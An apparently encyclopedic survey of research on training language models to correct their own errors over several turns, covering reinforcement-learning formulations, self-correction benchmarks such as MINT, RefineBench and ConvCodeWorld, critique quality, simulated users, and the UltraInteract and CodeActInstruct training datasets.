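# Training language models over several turns to correct their own errors from feedback and critiques

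## Training a model to correct itself over several turns

Multi-turn correction training is a family of methods for teaching a language model to improve an answer after a first attempt. Developers train the model on whole exchanges rather than single questions and answers. In each exchange, the model tries a task, receives feedback, and tries again. The feedback may be an error message, a failed test, a comment from a person or another model, or only a request to look again. Researchers have not settled whether a model trained this way gains a general skill of correction or just gives better answers to the kind of problem it was trained on.

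In a simple coding example, a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the element in the middle. A test runs the program on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5, but the program returns 3. The test software sends the model the input, the expected output and the actual output. The model then writes a second version that averages the two middle elements when the list has an even length, and this version passes the test.

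A *turn* is one response by the model and whatever it receives before its next response, so the median exchange has two turns. A *rollout* is the complete exchange, from the request to the last program. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in a given context. The *reward* is a number that scores an attempt, here 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any.

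Developers can train on such exchanges in two main ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability that the policy gives to example responses, such as the repaired median program together with the failed attempt before it. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) samples the model's own responses and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. SFT examples can come from a person, a stronger model or an old version of the same model, while RL mostly uses *on-policy data*, which the current version of the model has just produced. This difference matters for correction because a model that trains on others' mistakes may learn to repair errors it never makes.

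### The exchange as a decision problem

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, set out the usual formal version. They convert an ordinary dataset of problems and answers into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice leads to a new state. The state *s* is the text of the problem plus all earlier attempts and all feedback on them. The action *a* is a whole response, however long. Once the model has responded, the feedback *f* arrives, and the next state is simply the three pieces of text joined together:

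*s′* = [*s*, *a*, *f*]

The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is 1 if an answer checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy *π* with the highest expected total over *T* turns:

maximise E[ *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ], with each *a* drawn from *π*( · | *s*) and *t* running up to *T*

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, use the same set-up with two attempts.

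Maximizing this sum can favour a policy that never corrects itself. For example, a policy that is right on 70% of problems at the first attempt and then repeats its answers has an expected total of 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.40. A policy that is right on 60% at first and 75% after revision has a lower total, 1.35. Kumar and colleagues use the term *behaviour collapse* for this outcome, in which the model learns to give its best first answer and then hardly changes it. A higher final score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to correct itself.

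### Where the correction comes from

The feedback *f* can carry anything from no information to a full diagnosis.

The setting with the least feedback is *intrinsic self-correction*, where the model revises with no outside information about whether its answer is right. Kumar and colleagues send the same request, "There might be an error in the solution above", after every first attempt, right or wrong. The request doesn't identify any specific error. In one of their examples, the model has to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It gets as far as 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. After the request, it replaces 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and gets 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

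Telling a model only that its answer is wrong gives it one bit of information. Qu and colleagues do this by prompting the model that its response is not correct and asking it to try again. Giving this feedback accurately requires knowing the right answer, so in mathematics it is mostly available during training. Qu and colleagues test their models in two ways. In one, a checker looks at each answer and stops the exchange at the first correct one. In the other, there is no checker, so the model has to retry whatever it answered, and a majority vote over the attempts picks the result. In this second mode, the model is told "not correct" after right answers as well as wrong ones, so the setup differs from intrinsic self-correction only in the wording of the prompt.

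*Environment feedback*, the information produced by running or checking an attempt, is still available when the model is used after training, provided there is something to run. This is true for much of programming, but not all of it. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* that real software projects often have incomplete specifications and lack a test for each individual piece of code.

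A *critique* is a written comment on what is wrong with an answer or how to fix it. For the median program, it might be "The function ignores lists of even length." Either a user or a second model can write critiques, so they are available when the model is in use. But a critic that reads the reference answer before commenting can only work during training. If a model critiques its own answer without a tool or answer key, the critique adds no outside information, so this counts as intrinsic self-correction.

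Kumar and colleagues compute the reward with a checker that scores every attempt during training. The model never sees these scores, and the checker is not used after training.

### Measuring correction

*Correction gain* is accuracy on the second attempt minus accuracy on the first. It has two parts, wrong answers fixed and right answers spoiled:

correction gain = share of problems fixed − share of problems spoiled

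Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. When it revises, it fixes 6 of the 40 wrong answers and changes 1 of the 60 right answers to a wrong one. It ends with 65 right, a gain of 5 points. A model that fixed 20 answers and spoiled 15 would also gain 5 points, but its revisions would be much less trustworthy. The first score also limits the gain, since a model that starts with 95 right can gain at most 5 points.

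Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, before any correction training. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model changed its answer from wrong to right on 4.6% of all problems, which was about one in ten of those it had first got wrong. It changed its answer from right to wrong on 15.8%, nearly a third of those it had first got right.

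### What prompting alone achieved

Early studies had reported large gains from asking models to review their work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of those gains to the way the experiments were set up. The first problem was that some studies checked each answer against an answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure, then removed the key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer.

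| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (factual questions) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

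All six gains turn into losses. Some are small, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test (100 for HotpotQA), so a two-point drop on a 200-question test is four questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is much larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. With the answer key, multiple choice can instead inflate the gains, because a model told that its choice was wrong can raise its score by guessing among the remaining options.

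The second problem was a weak first prompt. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review step clearly required it to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts without review, and adding the review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

Each revision takes another call to the model, which could instead be used for a fresh attempt. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%.

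Olausson and colleagues applied the same test to code repair, where the model does get real feedback. Their procedure adds one step to the median example. After the program fails a test, the model writes an explanation of the failure and uses it to write a repair. With GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of Python programming problems, ten initial programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many tasks as the same total number of independently sampled programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many, so repair does not always beat starting over, even when the model sees the error message.

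Olausson and colleagues also looked for the step that limits self-correction. They took 40 failing GPT-4 programs and had human programmers explain the errors. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The model could often repair a program once it had a sound diagnosis, although models do not always use correct advice.

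Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and similarly found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself in general tasks without outside help. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than solving, such as listing names that the model can verify one by one. Models could correct themselves with reliable outside feedback or after fine-tuning, though many of the fine-tuned systems needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

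Qu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both argued that models often have the knowledge needed to solve a problem but fail to use it, even when asked to try again. If so, training models to correct themselves might help them use that knowledge, although SFT on recorded corrections turned out to have its own failures.

More recent results weaken the verdict of 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) prompted five newer models to review their answers without outside feedback, and found a gain on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for values that make a logical formula true and are hard to solve but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on these problems without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning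 benchmark, the same model corrected its answers to 12.75% of the problems but changed correct answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, already at 80.9% on the open-ended BBEH questions, gained only 1.4 points. These results fit the exception that Kamoi and colleagues allowed for. The objection about extra computation remains, however, because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over several independent answers.

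### Revision within a single response

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, often return to earlier steps partway through, so a correction can happen within one turn. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, where the model re-examines a step although nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. Proactive correction was largely absent from ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models.

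It is less clear how much this re-examination achieves. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located the first candidate answer in each response from eight reasoning models and examined the text that followed. Over 90% of the later passages confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. This method does not count errors that a model catches before it gives its first candidate answer.

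It may also miss corrections that leave no trace in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives evidence of such corrections. Researchers planted errors in the working of reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On school mathematics problems, the models reached the right final answer without correcting the planted error in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%.

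d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed small models through training with GRPO, an RL method that scores each rollout against the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same problem. Changes of strategy in mid-response occurred in about 6.3% of more than a million responses, grew no more frequent with training, and seldom helped. Asking the model to reconsider when its uncertainty was high did help, by 8.41 points on a set of 500 MATH problems. These were models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with at most 1,000 training steps, so the result says little about the largest systems.

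Two of these studies examine what training teaches, and they reach different conclusions. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on worked solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. The versions trained on the most re-checking scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later correction for only 0.3.

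In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that self-correction behaved more like a habit that transfers between subjects. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and defined the model's "blind spot" as the proportional drop in how often it recovered in the second case. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28.4% of identical errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 28.4/80, or 64.5%, which was the average for the 14 non-reasoning models he tested. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning one non-reasoning model on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%, and it improved on mathematics even though over 98% of the examples came from other subjects. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the average blind spot by 89.3%.

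Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, likewise found that ordinary models can recover from errors planted in their working, and they suggest that reasoning training amplifies an existing ability. But a model may well know how to fix planted errors. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes, this time in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

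## MINT: measuring what models gain from tools and written feedback

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built MINT, a benchmark that measures how well language models use feedback, and ran 20 models through it. MINT distinguishes environment feedback, which comes from code the model runs, from critiques, which GPT-4 writes in place of a human user. Wang and colleagues didn't train any model on these exchanges, so the scores reflect what the models could already do.

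### How an exchange runs

The model has up to five turns to solve a task. In each turn it can write out its reasoning, and then it either runs Python code or proposes a solution. If it runs code, the model receives whatever the interpreter prints, including error messages. On reasoning questions the code can also call a Wikipedia search, and in household tasks it can call commands such as opening a fridge. The model may propose only two solutions, and a reminder after each turn states how many turns and proposals are left.

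In the basic condition, the model interacts with what Wang and colleagues call a lazy user. A program compares each proposed solution with the correct answer. If the first is wrong, the user replies only "Your answer is wrong". The exchange ends when the model proposes a correct solution, uses up both proposals or runs out of turns.

In the second condition, GPT-4 adds a critique after every turn, even when the model only ran code. In one exchange, GPT-3.5 must find the product of the three roots of *x*³ − 3*x* − 5 = 0. It picks a correct formula, minus the constant term divided by the leading coefficient, but enters the constant as 5 instead of −5 and gets −5. GPT-4 approves this wrong answer and tells GPT-3.5 to submit it. GPT-4 then attributes the error to the formula and offers another one with the constant −5 already filled in. This diagnosis is mistaken, because the two formulas are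 equivalent for a cubic, but the constant now has the right sign. GPT-3.5 computes 5, submits it and passes.

### Choosing the 586 problems

Wang and colleagues started with 29,307 problems from eight existing datasets. They kept 586: 316 reasoning questions, 136 programming problems and 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-only simulator of a home.

MINT first dropped multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options, because a model allowed two proposals could do well on them by guessing. It also dropped whole topics that GPT-3.5 tended to finish quickly. MINT then had GPT-3.5 attempt the remaining problems and removed those the model finished within two turns (fewer than two, according to the appendix). Finally, it sampled from each dataset, preserving the ratio of problems GPT-3.5 had solved to those it had failed. This process kept all 134 ALFWorld tasks but only 76 of the 13,985 questions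 in MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

This filter is based on the performance of one model, GPT-3.5. Removing the problems that GPT-3.5 finished fastest makes its score with a single turn almost certain to be low, and it scored 2.7%. Its improvement per turn then looks steep, and it was the steepest of any model tested. Claude-2 scored 26.4% with one turn on the same problems, but they were not filtered by how fast Claude-2 finished them. The filter also favours problems on which extra turns can help, so the gains on MINT are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary mix of requests.

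### Three measures

The success rate SRₖ is the percentage of problems a model solves when it has at most *k* turns. Wang and colleagues ran each model afresh for every limit from 1 to 5. They then fitted a straight line to the five scores by least squares, choosing the intercept *a* and slope *b* that minimise

Σ (*a* + *b*·*k* − SRₖ)², summed over *k* = 1 to 5

The slope estimates how many points each extra turn adds. With these five values of *k* it reduces to

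*b* = (−2·SR₁ − SR₂ + SR₄ + 2·SR₅) / 10

For claude-instant-1, a small Anthropic model of the time, the five scores were 12.1, 32.2, 39.2, 44.4 and 45.9:

*b* = (−24.2 − 32.2 + 44.4 + 91.8) / 10 = 7.98

That is about 8 points a turn, but the gains were very uneven. The second turn added 20.1 points, the third 7.0, the fourth 5.2 and the fifth 1.5. Wang and colleagues therefore call the slope a rough estimate. Much of the second turn's gain may not come from correcting errors. With only one turn, the model has to answer before running any code, so the second turn is its first chance to use the tool.

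The *feedback gain* is the success rate at five turns with GPT-4's critiques minus the rate without them. For claude-instant-1 it is 52.4 − 45.9 = 6.5 points. Unlike correction gain, which compares two attempts in the same exchange, feedback gain compares two separate sets of exchanges. Both sets have the same limits on turns and proposals, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

### The results of 2023

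Slopes ranged from 1.1 to 8.2 points per turn, which Wang and colleagues round to 1 to 8. GPT-4's critiques raised the other models' scores by 1.7 to 17.2 points. These models are all obsolete now, but several of the patterns reappeared in later work.

A better first answer did not guarantee a better result after several turns. Claude-2 led claude-instant-1 by 26.4% to 12.1% with one turn, but trailed it by 39.9% to 45.9% with five. Wang and colleagues interpret this as claude-instant-1 being better at improving through interaction, but the scores by task type suggest that its advantage was narrower. At five turns, Claude-2 was still slightly ahead on reasoning (52.2% to 50.0%) and code (36.8% to 35.3%). The whole reversal came from the household tasks, where claude-instant-1 scored 47.0% and Claude-2 only 14.2%.

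GPT-4's score did not improve when it received its own critiques. It went from 69.5% to 68.8%, a difference of about four problems. This agrees with the early findings on intrinsic self-correction.

Wang and colleagues also kept GPT-3.5 as the solver and changed the critic. GPT-4's critiques raised GPT-3.5's score by 15.2 points. Critiques from CodeLLaMA-34B-Instruct raised it by 3.2, although that model's own success rate was 19.1 points below GPT-3.5's. Critiques from a long-context version of GPT-3.5, whose own success rate was 4.1 points above GPT-3.5's, lowered the score by 10.4, and those from LLaMA-2-70B-chat lowered it by 14.0. Wang and colleagues concluded that solving and critiquing could be unrelated abilities. The evidence for this is thin. They tested seven critics with only one solver, the best critic was also the best solver, and a gain of 3.2 points is about 19 problems, which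 is not far outside the sampling error for a set of this size.

### Whether instruction tuning and RLHF did harm

The MINT study claims that the usual final steps of training made models worse over several turns. A *base* model has only learned to continue text. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which is SFT on requests and good replies, and often RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. CodeLLaMA-34B scored 11.1 points lower after instruction tuning, or 15.4 points lower when GPT-4 wrote critiques. LLaMA-2-70B scored 8.5 points lower after RLHF, or 8.7 points lower with critiques.

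The scores by task type, all at five turns without critiques, show where the losses fell:

| Model | Reasoning | Household | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-34B, base | 17.4 | 63.4 | 18.4 | 28.2 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B, instruction-tuned | 14.9 | 37.3 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, base | 18.7 | 59.0 | 12.5 | 26.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, RLHF | 20.2 | 21.6 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, base | 3.5 | 50.0 | 5.2 | 14.5 |
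| LLaMA-2-13B, RLHF | 19.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 11.9 |

Formatting errors caused part of CodeLLaMA's drop. MINT requires code to appear between particular markers. On every programming problem, the instruction-tuned 34B model used a different marker, one its developers had used when generating its training data, so MINT's software could not read the result. Programming problems are less than a quarter of the benchmark, though, so the wrong marker accounts for at most 3.8 of the 11.1 lost points. Another 6.0 came from the household tasks, where the model almost never broke the format.

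RLHF improved LLaMA-2's performance on reasoning tasks, slightly for the 70B model and a lot for the 13B model. Both models did far worse on the household tasks after RLHF, even though the 13B model had no recorded format failures on them. The 70B model's gain from feedback barely changed, from 8.9 points before RLHF to 8.7 after. The LLaMA-2 results are therefore much better evidence that RLHF hurts performance in one simulated home than that it hurts the use of feedback in general.

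In three exceptions, tuning seemed to help. Lemur-70B rose from 26.3% to 37.0%, and Vicuna-7B scored 12.6% against 9.7% for its LLaMA-2 base model. Both had trained on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its multi-turn exchanges may have helped. CodeLLaMA-7B rose from 4.3% to 8.7%, but its base model had produced unreadable output in more than half of its turns, so tuning may mostly have taught it the format.

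Training on ShareGPT data also harmed Vicuna-13B. About 15% of ShareGPT conversations contain a stray backslash before an underscore, which is a syntax error in Python, and Vicuna-13B reproduced this error on 90% of the programming problems. In one exchange, GPT-4 gave three rounds of feedback to remove the backslashes. Each reply from Vicuna-13B included an apology, but its code for the interpreter still contained them.

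Wang and colleagues write that it is "hard to conclude that RLHF in general hurts model performance". They compared finished models from different developers, which differ in much more than their use of RLHF.

### What the critic knew

A critic that has seen the correct solution can reveal it, which would make the solver appear to have corrected itself. In MINT's main experiments, GPT-4 acted as the critic without seeing the solution. Its prompt has a field for the correct solution and a request not to disclose it, but that field contained only "NOT GIVEN". GPT-4 did see the rest of the exchange, including the message that a proposed solution was wrong.

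This rules out copying from the key, but a critique could still contain all or most of GPT-4's own solution. GPT-4 could solve 69.5% of the problems itself, while GPT-3.5 could solve only 36.2%. In the cubic example, GPT-4 wrote out the full calculation and left only the arithmetic to GPT-3.5. The gain from feedback therefore reflects both the solver's skill in using advice and the critic's skill at the task.

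Wang and colleagues varied the critiques given to GPT-3.5. The usual written critiques added 15.1 points in this comparison. Reducing each critique to "good" or "bad" cut the gain to 2.7 points, so most of the benefit came from the text. Giving critiques only when the model proposed a solution, rather than after every turn, cut the gain to 4.1 points.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 saw the correct solution. The gain on code rose from 9.6 points to 18.4, and on reasoning from 13.4 to 16.9. Better diagnosis or leaked answers could explain these increases, and the two can't be separated in this comparison. On the household tasks, a gain of 24.6 points became a loss of 9.0. They suspect that GPT-4 became confused when it compared the model's route through the house with a different correct route.

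### Simulated critics and real users

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's critiques with human ones. They took 113 exchanges, cut each one off at a random turn, and had two people write the next critique. Two other people judged GPT-4's critique more helpful than the human one in 54.9% of cases and equally helpful in 36.3%. GPT-3.5 solved 32.7% of the problems when it continued from a human critique and 33.6% when it continued from a GPT-4 critique, a difference of one problem.

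The critiques in this check came from annotators whose job was to write useful feedback and who spent about a minute and a half on each one, which ordinary users may not do. Several later benchmarks for tool use, including τ-bench and ToolSandbox (both compared in *ToolTurns*, 2026), replace the critic with a model playing a customer who reacts to the assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench's 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake they quietly changed course where a person would have complained. Assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator 76.0, and more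 capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

Simulated users may also reveal whether an answer is right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' actual replies with simulated ones in 1,777 real conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a simulator based on a GPT model objected after 27.1% of both. The simulator's objections depended instead on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it objected 21.1% of the time if the assistant was right and 48.8% if the assistant was wrong, compared with 19.3% and 23.8% for real users. Another model judged who was right, so these labels are imperfect. A model that learns to revise whenever a simulated user objects is learning from a signal about correctness that real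 users mostly don't provide.

### Later evaluations of the same design

MINT measures the gain from feedback by comparing exchanges with and without critiques. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 13 newer open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model acted both as a solver and as a critic for every other model. Solvers had up to ten attempts, and a checker stopped the exchange at the first correct one. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved by the end when solvers received only a request to revise, their own critiques, or critiques from the best critic for each solver.

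| Task set | Request to revise | Own critiques | Best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Solvers improved roughly half as much from retrying alone as they did with the best critic. The results in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best of 13 critics after seeing the results. Self-critique helped some models a great deal and hurt others. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4% with plain retries to 62.9% with its own critiques, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%.

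This larger comparison supports two of MINT's observations. First, the model that does best on the first attempt is not always ahead after several. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68.3% of problems at the first attempt and Gemma 4 31B solved 57.5%, but after ten attempts Gemma led by 91.1% to about 81%. Second, weaker solvers are sometimes better critics. This happened in roughly 30% to 41% of pairs, depending on the task set, though better solvers tended to be better critics on all four sets. The choice of solver explained more than three quarters of the variation in improvement, and the choice of critic explained much less.

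Cupiał and colleagues withheld the answer from the critic in their main runs and tested the effect of providing it separately. Providing it raised the share of language puzzles solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%, but made little difference in mathematics or programming. They also had a model check for leaks, which it found in no more than 5% of critiques. Because one problem can draw nine critiques, a larger share of problems could be affected. As in MINT, a critic can also reveal a solution it worked out itself. In one grid puzzle, a critic without the answer listed the correct rotation for all four parts of the figure.

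The nearest equivalent for closed models is *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. A response passes only if it meets all of them. Over five turns without guidance, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 18.7% to 20.8%. When the user named the unmet requirements after each turn, the rates reached 79.0% and 98.4%, respectively.

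These guided scores are easy to overinterpret because the feedback gives the model the grading criteria. Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers and graded the responses against the same items. When they disclosed only half of the items, models fixed those and made little progress on the rest. The results show that strong models of 2025 could carry out specific instructions but had more difficulty finding the faults themselves.

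*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether training on one kind of feedback helps a model use another. It gives models 1,140 Python problems and up to ten rounds of revision, with compiler messages, test results and critiques combined in nine ways. GPT-4o writes the critiques, either as a novice who mostly restates the error messages or as an expert who has seen the correct program. Each figure below is the percentage of problems solved by the last round.

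| Model | First answer | Full tests | Full tests and novice critiques | Expert critiques, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 82.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 35.2 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 |
| ReflectionCoder-6.7B | 37.4 | 40.7 | 50.4 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 41.6 | 46.1 | 56.6 | 85.4 |
| ReflectionCoder-33B | 41.6 | 44.9 | 57.2 | 81.4 |

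GPT-4o could use test results directly. The weakest model gained almost nothing from test results but gained 40 points from the critiques of an expert who had seen the solution. Han and colleagues checked these critiques for leaked code, but a gain this large still depends heavily on what the critic knows.

The ReflectionCoder models are DeepSeek-Coder models trained further on one combination of feedback, full tests with novice critiques. With that combination, the smaller and larger models finished 2.2 and 0.6 points ahead of the originals. With expert critiques, which were new to them, they finished 3.7 and 4.0 points behind. Even with the familiar combination, there is little sign that the training improved correction. The smaller model started 2.2 points higher than its original and improved by the same amount, 13.0 points. The larger model improved by 15.6 points, compared with 15.0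 for its original.

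## UltraInteract and CodeActInstruct: recorded dialogues of error and repair

Two groups that included members of the MINT team used MINT's interaction format to record training data in bulk. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced UltraInteract, and *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeActInstruct. In both datasets, existing models attempt problems over several turns, and another model then trains on their attempts.

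### Growing a preference tree

UltraInteract covers 85,918 problems in mathematics, programming and logic from 12 existing datasets. Each problem is the root of a *preference tree*, whose other nodes are attempts at solving it. For a request to write a median function, a tree could grow like this:

1. Models write one correct and one incorrect program. The correct one averages the two middle elements of an even-length list, and its branch ends there. The incorrect one always returns a single element.
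2. A Python interpreter runs the incorrect program and returns its output or error message, together with a verdict that the solution is wrong. GPT-4, which can see the reference answer, adds a critique saying that even-length lists need separate treatment.
3. With all of this in context, models write another pair. The correct program repairs the fault and ends its branch. The incorrect one, which might average the wrong two elements, gets its own feedback and leads to a third pair.

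Each tree has at most five turns. Of the 72,583 problems with interactive trees, 34,032 went past the first turn and 15,063 reached the fifth.

The incorrect and correct attempts in a pair usually come from different models. One of four open-weight models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, supplies the incorrect attempt. To get the correct one, Yuan and colleagues sample 20 attempts, by default from GPT-3.5, and switch to GPT-4 Turbo if none is right. If that fails too, they give the model the reference solution to work from, so some of the recorded repairs are rewritten from the reference solution.

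### Training Eurus on the trees

The Eurus models start from Mistral-7B and CodeLLaMA-70B and are trained in two stages. The first is SFT on all 286,979 correct attempts, mixed with general conversations. Yuan and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that training worked better when they left the earlier attempts and feedback out of the context, so each SFT example from the dialogues contains only a problem and a correct attempt.

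The model first trains on the repairs in the second stage, preference learning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses to the same context *x*. In the median tree, *x* is just the request at the first turn, and by the second it also includes the failed program, its output and the critique. Yuan and colleagues used about 220,000 such pairs from UltraInteract and 340,000 from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

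They compared three methods, called DPO, KTO and NCA. DPO scores a response *y* by how much its probability has risen since the SFT stage, whose policy is *π*₀:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log [ *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*) ], with *β* = 0.1

It then minimises −log *σ*( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ), where *y*⁺ is the correct attempt, *y*⁻ the incorrect one and *σ* the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can fall while the correct attempt becomes less likely, as long as the incorrect one's score drops faster. This happened in training. With the 70B model, the scores fell without limit and the run failed. Under KTO and NCA, the correct attempts kept positive scores.

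The table compares MINT success rates after five turns with average scores on the single-turn tests in the same subjects (three tests in code and five in mathematics).

| Model | Code, single turn | Code, MINT | Mathematics, single turn | Mathematics, MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, SFT only | 44.9 | 15.4 | 54.2 | 28.4 |
| with DPO | 37.0 | 20.6 | 52.5 | 32.4 |
| with KTO | 44.5 | 19.1 | 55.6 | 43.6 |
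| with NCA | 43.4 | 21.3 | 56.0 | 38.7 |
| Eurus-70B, SFT only | 61.0 | 31.6 | 60.3 | 40.4 |
| with KTO | 57.0 | 39.0 | 62.7 | 49.8 |
| with NCA | 61.5 | 38.2 | 63.4 | 39.6 |

The MINT code score rose in all five comparisons, although the single-turn code average fell in four of them. This suggests that the models learned something specific to interaction from the pairs. The gains are small, at 5 to 10 of MINT's 136 programming problems. The models may also have learned how to work with an interpreter, which the SFT examples hardly show, rather than how to make better repairs.

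Yuan and colleagues credit the multi-turn gains to UltraInteract as well as the algorithms, because SFT used only its single-turn data. But the second stage also added UltraFeedback, and they never trained a model on only the first-turn pairs or without the critiques. Their data ablations all concern the SFT stage, whose data contains no repairs. Eurus-70B's headline results outside its training data, 33.3% on LeetCode programming problems and 32.6% on the university-level questions of TheoremQA, are single-turn scores.

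### Selecting exchanges for CodeActInstruct

CodeActInstruct is much smaller, with 7,139 exchanges, and has no critiques. As in MINT, the model acts by writing Python code. The tasks come from five datasets covering web search, mathematics, programming, questions about tables, and household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. GPT-3.5 and two early Claude models made most of the attempts, and GPT-4 tried some of the problems that none of them could solve.

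Wang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompts to encourage testing and repair. In one, a program must find the greatest number of diagonal moves on a route of a given length, or print −1 if the destination is out of reach. The first version prints 1, 6 and 8 for three sample cases whose correct answers are 1, 6 and −1. The solver realises that the program never checks whether the destination is too far away, adds the check, reruns the code and submits it.

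Wang and colleagues started with successful exchanges of more than two turns and gave preference to those in which the model made an error and later fixed it. They removed exchanges in which every piece of code failed, even if the final answer was right, and those that broke the format. These filters removed only 259 of 7,398 exchanges, so either most already contained a repair or the preference for repairs had little effect on the final mix.

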